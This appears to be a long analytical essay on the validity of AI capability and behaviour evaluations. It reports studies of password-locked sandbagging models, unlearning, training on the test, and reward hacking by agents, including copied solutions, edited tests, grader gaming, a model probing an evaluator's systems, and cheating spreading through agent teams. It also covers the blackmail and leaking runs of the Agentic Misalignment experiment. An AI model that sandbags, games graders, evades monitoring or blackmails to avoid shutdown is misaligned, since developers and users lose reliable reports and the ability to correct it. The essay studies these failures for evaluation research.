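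The lock also follows a simple rule that depends only on whether the password is present. A model that underperforms for other reasons may do so in ways that depend on the situation and are much harder to reverse. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover than in a model that learned it incidentally.

Some of Le and colleagues' locks were also crude. Their largest model scored 98 points lower without the password, so it got almost every question wrong, while random guessing would have got about a quarter right. A model can hardly score that far below chance unless it can identify the correct answers and avoid them. Natural underperformance might look much more like ordinary weakness, and Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging harder to detect in models that imitated a real weaker model.

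A model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might also resist the training, although Taylor and colleagues note that any reasoning it wrote down about its strategy could make it easier to catch. Le and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether their edit works on sandbagging that arises naturally. High recovery rates on locked models are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can release an ability, but they don't measure how much a real model might still be hiding.

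### Training on some facts and testing on others

A developer who wants a model to forget dangerous information may use "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove it. If the model later relearns the information from a few examples, critics say it had only been hidden. But Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that there is no reliable baseline for how quickly a model should learn something it has truly lost.

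Their solution is to use facts that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing when other events happened doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The experiment has four steps:

1. Make the model unlearn a whole set of such facts.
2. Split the set at random into two groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on the first group.
4. Test it on the second.

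Training on the first group can't teach the second, so if the model now gets the second group right, it must still have had those facts. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, and gave the original model the same training for comparison:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The comparison also controls for much of the effect of format, because both models get the same practice at answering the questions.

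The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model gets back to 53%, the recovery rate is about 88%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered (53 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 80%, of the original's above-chance performance.

As a check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these people, trained it on one group, and tested it on the other. Its best score on the second group was 31.2%. The small excess over the 25% expected from guessing could be luck, because they reported the highest score from several attempts.

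A weakness of the design is that questions about independent facts can still share a cue, such as a longer correct option. A model could learn the cue from the first group and use it on the second. This is unlikely to matter for questions about years, but it could for the questions Deeb and Roger took from the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP, where such cues are common.

The design doesn't work for skills, either, because learning to fix one program helps with fixing others, so researchers can't split programming into two unrelated halves. The same is true of many of the hacking skills that safety evaluators care about. Failing to recover the facts also doesn't prove that they are gone, since a model could hide each one separately.

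It would also help to know how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues kept biology documents out of their models' original training, then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The models still had little of the knowledge after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. By contrast, attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training. If an ability takes something like 10,000 steps to appear, the training probably taught it.

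### Getting used to the test

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by making a type of question familiar. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. From about that date, developers had begun to include more material resembling test questions in their training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the newer models' advantage with the equation

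accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones with the same computing power.

Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the mathematics test GSM8K. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests. Older models given this practice also outscored their untouched versions by a margin similar to the original gap.

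For multiple-choice questions, the gain seems to have come largely from handling the format better. On two other tests, newer models had no clear advantage when the evaluators calculated the probability of each answer separately, but they did better when the same questions appeared as a list of lettered options. If an older model knew the answers but couldn't handle the list, practice let it use what it already knew, and the gain was genuine elicitation. GSM8K is less clear because the models practiced on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which could easily have taught them some mathematics. In that case, the older models caught up partly by learning.

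Unfamiliarity with the format could also have undermined O'Brien and colleagues' main result. Their filtered models might have done badly on WMDP-Bio because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach the relevant biology. On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions left after excluding the cue-prone ones, the unfiltered model's accuracy rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model's from 33.87% to 35.83%.

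Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed just under ten. Lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the filtered model's low score. But both models had already seen millions of documents containing instructions and questions in their original training, so the small gains don't mean that format rarely matters.

### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally rewards a model for correct answers. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that rewards given at random also raised scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers.

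A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any. That doesn't show that the gain is genuine elicitation, because Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

One explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of problems it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If memorisation is the explanation, the training released test answers that were already in the model.

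Another possibility is that the training method amplifies whatever the model already does often, and Qwen often solves problems by writing code, which works well on this test. Other researchers think this effect is too small to matter and have found gains in other kinds of model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links random rewards mainly to a change in how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

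An artificially low starting score can also exaggerate the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen and found that the model's initial accuracy was probably too low because of a mismatch between the training and testing set-ups. The version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions gained very little. Some of the original model's improvement may therefore have come from learning to respond in the expected way, which a better prompt might also have achieved.

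*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examines how far weak baselines explain the gains that other researchers had reported. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Wang and Heckel had every model practice on the test, first with one question and its answer, then with the remaining questions without answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for giving the answer it gave most often. After this practice, the trained versions had almost no lead over the original.

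Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can't supply correct answers from outside, so the original model probably had most of the ability already. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had earlier been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. It kept its lead after all the models had further training, as one would expect if the earlier training had taught it something new.

To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores were nearly the same. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because Qwen may already have been trained on both halves. Their similar results on AIME 2025 are more convincing, but each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model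 Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning gave modest gains at best and tended to overfit such small tests, while fine-tuning on worked examples gave gains that carried over to other tests.

### Training a model to behave well

The same problem arises when developers train a model to behave better and then test its behaviour. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes acted badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to correct this in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

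That gain looks test-wise. The models had learned how to act in one kind of story, much as the models in the tic-tac-toe test had learned one sequence of moves.

Other training generalised better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It couldn't have been repeating practised responses, because advising a person is quite different from being an AI threatened with shutdown. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why.

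As in Deeb and Roger's experiment, the training and the test differed enough that rehearsal can't explain the result. But Kutasov and colleagues wanted to change the model, whereas Deeb and Roger wanted to know what was in it before they retrained it. For Kutasov and colleagues' purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the advice training strengthened an existing tendency or created a new one, as long as the better behaviour also appears in situations unlike either the training or the test.

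## What does a high score mean when an agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task?

Most of the tests discussed so far ask a model for an answer. In an agent test, the model works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. A grader, usually a program and sometimes another model, then checks the result, which might be repaired software or a secret string from a practice network. The tools that let an agent do the task may also let it look up the answer or interfere with the grader.

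Reward hacking, the agent's form of a test-wise gain, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the work. The name comes from training, where a high score earns the model a reward. METR notes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models get no reward for their scores on its tests, so a model that cheats there presumably learned to do so in training.

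### The scaffold's share of the score

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that limits how much the choice of scaffold can inflate the score. Evaluators choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. This guards against tuning the scaffold to particular tasks, but a loophole common to both sets could still raise the final score.

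In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety uses the same set-up for every model to make the comparison fair. But a fixed scaffold, like a fixed prompt, can underrate a model that works better with a different one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions a significant scaffold upgrade in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may be partly due to the upgrade.

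Scaffolds may also affect how often a model cheats. METR caught OpenAI's o3 reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, but the tasks were also harder and the scaffolds differed.

Adding web access to an agent's scaffold can produce both genuine and test-wise gains. It removes a limitation that attackers don't face, but it also lets the agent look up the answers if the test is built from published problems.

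### Cheating or an unplanned solution?

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. They work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the agent gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic check without fulfilling the task's purpose.

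An agent may also solve the task in a way nobody planned. Suppose a calendar program gives wrong dates in leap years, and the grader checks five dates.

| What the agent does | Kind of solution | Evidence that it can fix new bugs? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the published repair online and copies it | Solution contamination | No |
| Writes code that is right for those five dates only | Grader gaming | No |
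| Replaces the faulty code with a standard date library | Unplanned but legitimate | Yes |

Whether a shortcut should count as success sometimes depends on which ability the score is meant to measure. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, one task asked the agent to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead. This is evidence that GPT-4o could take that server offline, which some evaluators might care more about, but not that it could exploit the flaw. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's creators closed shortcuts like this one.

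Validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's, as CAISI's *Background* to the study argues. An agent that misunderstood the rules inflates the score as much as one that knowingly broke them. The model's intent matters much more when the same behaviour is used as evidence of its disposition.

### What evaluators found in the transcripts

Evaluators can seldom tell from a final score how an agent got it, so they read transcripts, which record the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool, and people checked every successful cheat the tool found. The table combines Hamin and Edelman's percentages with CAISI's counts for individual models.

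| Test | How the agent passed | Successful cheats found | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or fitted the code to the tests | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known flaws) | Disabled the server without using the flaw | Several models | 4.8% |

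These figures are lower bounds, and pooling the models hides differences between them. The 0.2% rate for removing checks or fitting code to the tests covers five models, but all five cases came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was about 1%. That is small, but it could decide a close comparison with a model that didn't cheat.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the secret string on at least one of the 40 Cybench tasks, and none guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests, but the edits had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before grading.

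METR looked for cheating in two ways. People read runs with suspiciously high scores, and a second model flagged runs for people to check. On a set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, the first method found three real cases and the second found four, with two cases found by both. If the methods missed cases independently, the usual estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which means both methods missed one case. These numbers are very small, and both methods probably miss the subtlest cheating, so the real total could well be higher.

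The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat in its own hacking tests, whether or not they worked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. AISI's rates included 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating that inflated those results.

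Asking the models was not a reliable way to find out. They did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they called their actions wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

### A test that rejected correct work

Reading transcripts to catch cheating corrects only scores that are too high. SWE-bench Verified also gave scores that were too low. Its 500 problems come from real bugs in open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI had experts screen the problems in 2024, then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

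OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.
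- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked things that the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, but it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the test. A model that could fix every described bug but never guessed a hidden requirement would therefore score at most about 84%, and the best reported score had reached 80.9%.

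Some models could pass the faulty tests because they had already learned the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to an option that the tests required but the description didn't, and correctly identified the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some original repairs or problem descriptions in detail. This proves that they had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores.

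One question can therefore contain both what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. The unstated function name makes it too hard for a capable programmer and too easy for a model that remembers the original repair. Removing memorised answers without fixing the tests would leave the scores too low.

### How far corrected scores fall

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but that test soon had problems too. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model. An auditing agent judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. gmagazine reports that the agent examined 731 runs without seeing which had passed. When Cursor restricted internet access and blocked access to the code's change history, the model's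 score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Retrieved repairs accounted for 0.63 × 87.1 ≈ 55 points of the original score. If the model had been unable to solve any of those problems alone, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It dropped by only 14 points, about a quarter of the 55. Assuming the model still solved the other problems, it apparently solved about three quarters of the ones it had previously looked up. Some of those solutions may have come from memory, which sealing the test environment can't prevent. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web.

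Other corrections were of similar size. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a repaired version from three Chinese research institutions, lowered one leading model's score by 21.48 points. CAISI also cites tests by Scale AI in which blocking a website that hosted many of the answers reduced performance by about 15%.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with a run in which the agent cheated. For METR this choice changed a result more than twentyfold. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

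P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and reported three estimates.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
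| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because the horizon can be far longer than the longest tasks. With β = 1, a model that succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 64 hours, while one that succeeds on 95% has a horizon of 304 hours. A few disputed runs on long tasks can change the estimate by weeks of human work.

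METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring work a user could rely on, but it may underestimate ability, since Cursor's figures suggest that models sometimes look up answers they could have worked out. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

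### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Cheating becomes harder to interpret when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that contained one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so passing the faulty test was a reliable sign of cheating.

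In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the grader had accepted it. These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% (4 of 68) |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% (30 of 68) |
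| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% (59 of 172) |

Acceptance clearly mattered, since the same cheat spread much less when the record labelled it as rejected. But many agents still copied rejected cheats. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contribute: acceptance works as permission, and the record supplies a method that passes.

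Cheating could carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% vs. 32%).

Vaid also planted one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate on the first problem to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the record had accepted the cheat (20% cheated) than after (82%).

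Other models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and most of the experiments planted the first cheat, so the percentages don't show how often teams cheat in ordinary use.

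These results matter for elicitation because evaluators often run several agents and keep the best result. Suppose each of 16 agents working separately has a 7% chance of cheating on a task that it can't pass honestly. The chance that at least one cheats is

1 − 0.93<sup>16</sup> ≈ 69%.

If the grader accepts a cheat, the team gets credit for a task that none of its agents can do. A shared record makes the problem worse, because 16 agents that agree may have copied one another.

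A team can also improve its score legitimately, for example by dividing the work or catching mistakes. To see how much of a gain is real, evaluators could grade the work with tests that the agents never see, and compare teams whose agents can see one another's grades with teams whose agents can't. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but also wants evaluations to let agents see one another's graded work, because deployed agents may do so. That set-up is right for measuring how a team tends to behave, although it can spoil a measurement of what the team is able to do.

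### Is cheating itself a warning sign?

An agent's cheating may give no evidence of whether it can do the task but still reveal another ability. In one AISI hacking test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a later case in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, none of them successful and none known to have caused harm. An evaluator who only marked these runs as failures would miss important evidence of the actions these agents might take.

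Most cheating is much weaker evidence of dangerous ability than a difficult exploit is. Searching for a published answer takes little skill, and guessing a secret string takes almost none. Evaluators should still test separately for the ability a difficult exploit seems to show, because one lucky success against a badly protected grader doesn't show how the agent would do against a well-defended system.

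The case for a worrying disposition is stronger. When METR asked o3 whether a cheat it had planned was what the user intended, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the standard error is about 9 points, so the rise to 95% may be chance, but the instructions are unlikely to have had a large effect. Human testers could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

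There is also evidence from settings other than tests. Rogero cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack in training also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. A study by the research group Transluce found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of a set of real coding sessions. OpenAI says in its safety report on GPT-5.6 that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low rate.

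A model may, however, treat a test as a puzzle in which any solution is allowed, particularly when the task is to hack something. On some tasks, o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive, and thinks that some models may have misunderstood the rules. Vaid's results also count against a fixed tendency to cheat, since one sentence about how grading worked raised the cheating rate from about 6% to 44%. But that sentence didn't cancel the rule against cheating, and a model that drops a rule so easily is still a problem.

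AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models improved, and the studies Rogero reviews have conflicting results, so cheating is not simply a by-product of greater ability. This makes it more plausible that training methods affect cheating and that developers could reduce it.

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

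## When does a prompt that changes a model's behaviour reveal a disposition?

A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Fragility is a disposition, and philosophers usually describe a disposition by a trigger, such as being struck, and a response, such as breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simplest account, which is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

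A claim about a disposition is incomplete until someone specifies what triggers it. "Arsenic is poisonous" normally means that it poisons humans who swallow it. "This model blackmails people" likewise needs a description of the situations in which the model does so, and much of the argument over behaviour tests is about which situations to specify.

### Masks and mimics

Philosophers have found counterexamples to the simple account. These correspond quite closely to ways in which evaluators can be misled by the test the account seems to suggest, which is to set up C and see whether the model does M.

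In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The untouched wire is dead, but it would conduct electricity if touched. Philosophers call such a device a fink. Training a model before testing it can work like a fink, because the training may create the tendency that the test detects. A prompt doesn't change what the model has learned, so two other cases matter more for prompts.

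In 1992, Mark Johnston gave the example of a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass is still disposed to break when struck, but the packing, called a mask, stops it from breaking. David Lewis described the opposite case in 1997. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it, rushes over and tears the dish apart. The man is a mimic because he makes the dish break when struck even though it isn't fragile.

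| | What the test shows | Possible causes in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | No harmful behaviour, although the tendency exists | A habit of refusing anything that looks suspicious; recognition of the test |
| Mimic | Harmful behaviour, although the tendency is absent | Role-play; instructions that lead the model to the behaviour |

When a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, that recognition both masks a bad tendency and mimics a good one.

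Some philosophers think these cases do not refute the simple account. Sungho Choi argues that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Likewise, the dish is disposed to break when struck near the man who hates styrofoam. Choi's approach is useful for AI tests because it replaces a dispute about what the model is "really" like with a more precise description. A model that makes threats only when a prompt casts it as a villain has a tendency to threaten people in that role, but not during office work. That tendency should matter to a company that runs a role-playing app.

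David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest that an object has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases that the trigger covers. For a language model this can be written as

tendency in C = sum of w(c) × p(c),

where p(c) is the chance of the behaviour in a particular situation c, and w(c) is that situation's share of everything C covers. The encyclopedia objects that nobody has a good way to set the weights. Evaluators have the same problem. A prompt that someone found by searching for misbehaviour gives an estimate of one p(c) and no information about its weight.

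### The blackmail experiment

The best-known case is Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment*. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that Kyle is having an affair. In the main version, Alex's standing instructions say that its primary goal is to serve American interests, while the company is turning towards a global strategy. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 of 100 runs.

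No one had instructed the model to behave this way. To find out what caused the behaviour, Anthropic removed the model's goal but kept the threat of replacement, and specified that the new system had the same priorities as the old one. In a separate scenario, Anthropic kept the conflict over goals, guaranteed that the model would not be replaced, and gave the model a chance to leak defence blueprints to a rival company.

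| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat alone | Leaking: goal conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and only one run of the leaking scenario produced a leak.

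Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 have similar rates in the first column but very different rates in the second. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing once it had no assigned goal to protect, so its 80% reflects what it will do in the service of a goal. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed at a high rate without one. Anthropic is unsure why, but suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

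### Did the prompt find the behaviour or supply it?

Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised these prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models, and removed the alternatives to it one by one. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board can't be reached, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him.

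Anthropic defends this as a search for early warnings. It knew of no such behaviour in real use and did not expect it to be common, but compared it to betrayal by human employees, which companies guard against even though it is rare. On this view, ordinary testing would almost never find the behaviour, so evaluators have to look for it deliberately.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that such a search shows much about what models tend to do. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

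A language model needs an input to act on, so researchers have to give it a situation, and their prompt can easily produce the behaviour they are testing for. Summerfield and colleagues think that many scheming experiments have this problem. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a warning about sandbagging, although a tendency to follow instructions explains it just as well. In other experiments, researchers give a model two conflicting goals and treat it as alarming when the model wavers. A model might waver in the same way over a harmless conflict, such as being told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

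They also compare the model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly, even while improvising, hasn't shown what he or she would do offstage.

Nostalgebraist, one of the harsher critics, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work", as the blogger thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. Thezvi grants that Nostalgebraist makes good points, but thinks Nostalgebraist applies an unfair standard of rigour and assumes without proof that current models recognise the set-up as artificial so well that the results mean nothing.

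Several of the studies that Summerfield and colleagues discuss can fairly be criticised for lacking controls, but that criticism is weaker against the blackmail experiment. It had a control that removed the model's motive, and the blackmail disappeared. However, removing the motive also changes the story. An affair, a deadline and a shutdown together suggest an obvious next scene, which an affair alone does not. The control therefore doesn't show whether the model was acting on a motive or continuing a story. Anthropic raises a similar concern, noting that the prompts put the important facts side by side and may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a detail's presence suggests that someone should use it.

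Later work at Anthropic gave the actor comparison some support. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often when it was. A settled drive to avoid shutdown shouldn't depend on the AI's name. In one experiment, training on the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

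If the story explanation is right, what looked like a drive for self-preservation was a real tendency to act out a story when the inputs resemble one. This isn't very reassuring, because an agent with a working email account sends real emails whether or not it is "in character". But the two explanations predict different dangers. A model with a drive to survive might look for opportunities during ordinary work, whereas a model that follows stories is most dangerous when its inputs already contain a plot, which an outsider could supply. In the leaking scenario, models sent blueprints to someone who merely claimed to work for the rival company.

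### Four questions about an elicited behaviour

The dispute becomes more tractable when it turns on particular features of the prompt and the results.

**How much of the behaviour does the prompt specify?** An instruction to answer wrongly specifies the behaviour completely. An instruction to pursue a goal "at all costs", which some scheming experiments use, leaves the model to find the method but practically permits any method. The blackmail prompt contains no such instruction, but it leaves blackmail as the only option that seems likely to work, and Anthropic says that the models preferred ethical options when they had them. Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate is therefore good evidence of what it did when it had to choose between harm and failure, but not of what it would do if it had a third option.

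It is hard to quantify how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* calls for a way to measure this, so that researchers could compare their prompts with the ones businesses write.

Claude Opus 4's harmful behaviour only partly survived natural rewording of the prompt. Removing the goal barely changed it. Adding a plain instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%, and a similar instruction cut leaking from 96% to 75%. The remaining rates are far too high for a model under explicit orders, but the drops show that one added sentence can change the behaviour substantially.

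Another change had a larger effect than Anthropic's discussion of it suggests. Researchers added a notice telling the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and should first work out which. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 said that the situation was real in 21.4% and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It said that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. In the other 13.8% it didn't commit itself, and Anthropic gives no rate. The overall rate must therefore lie between

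0.214 × 55.1 + 0.648 × 6.5 ≈ 16%

and about 30%, which would require blackmail in every uncommitted run. Without the notice it was 86% or more. Simply asking the model to think about where it was removed most of the behaviour.

Anthropic tuned the prompts on Claude, but they also led Gemini 2.5 Flash to blackmail in 96% of runs and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. A quirk of Claude can't explain these rates, but a story that many models have learned from the same kinds of text could.

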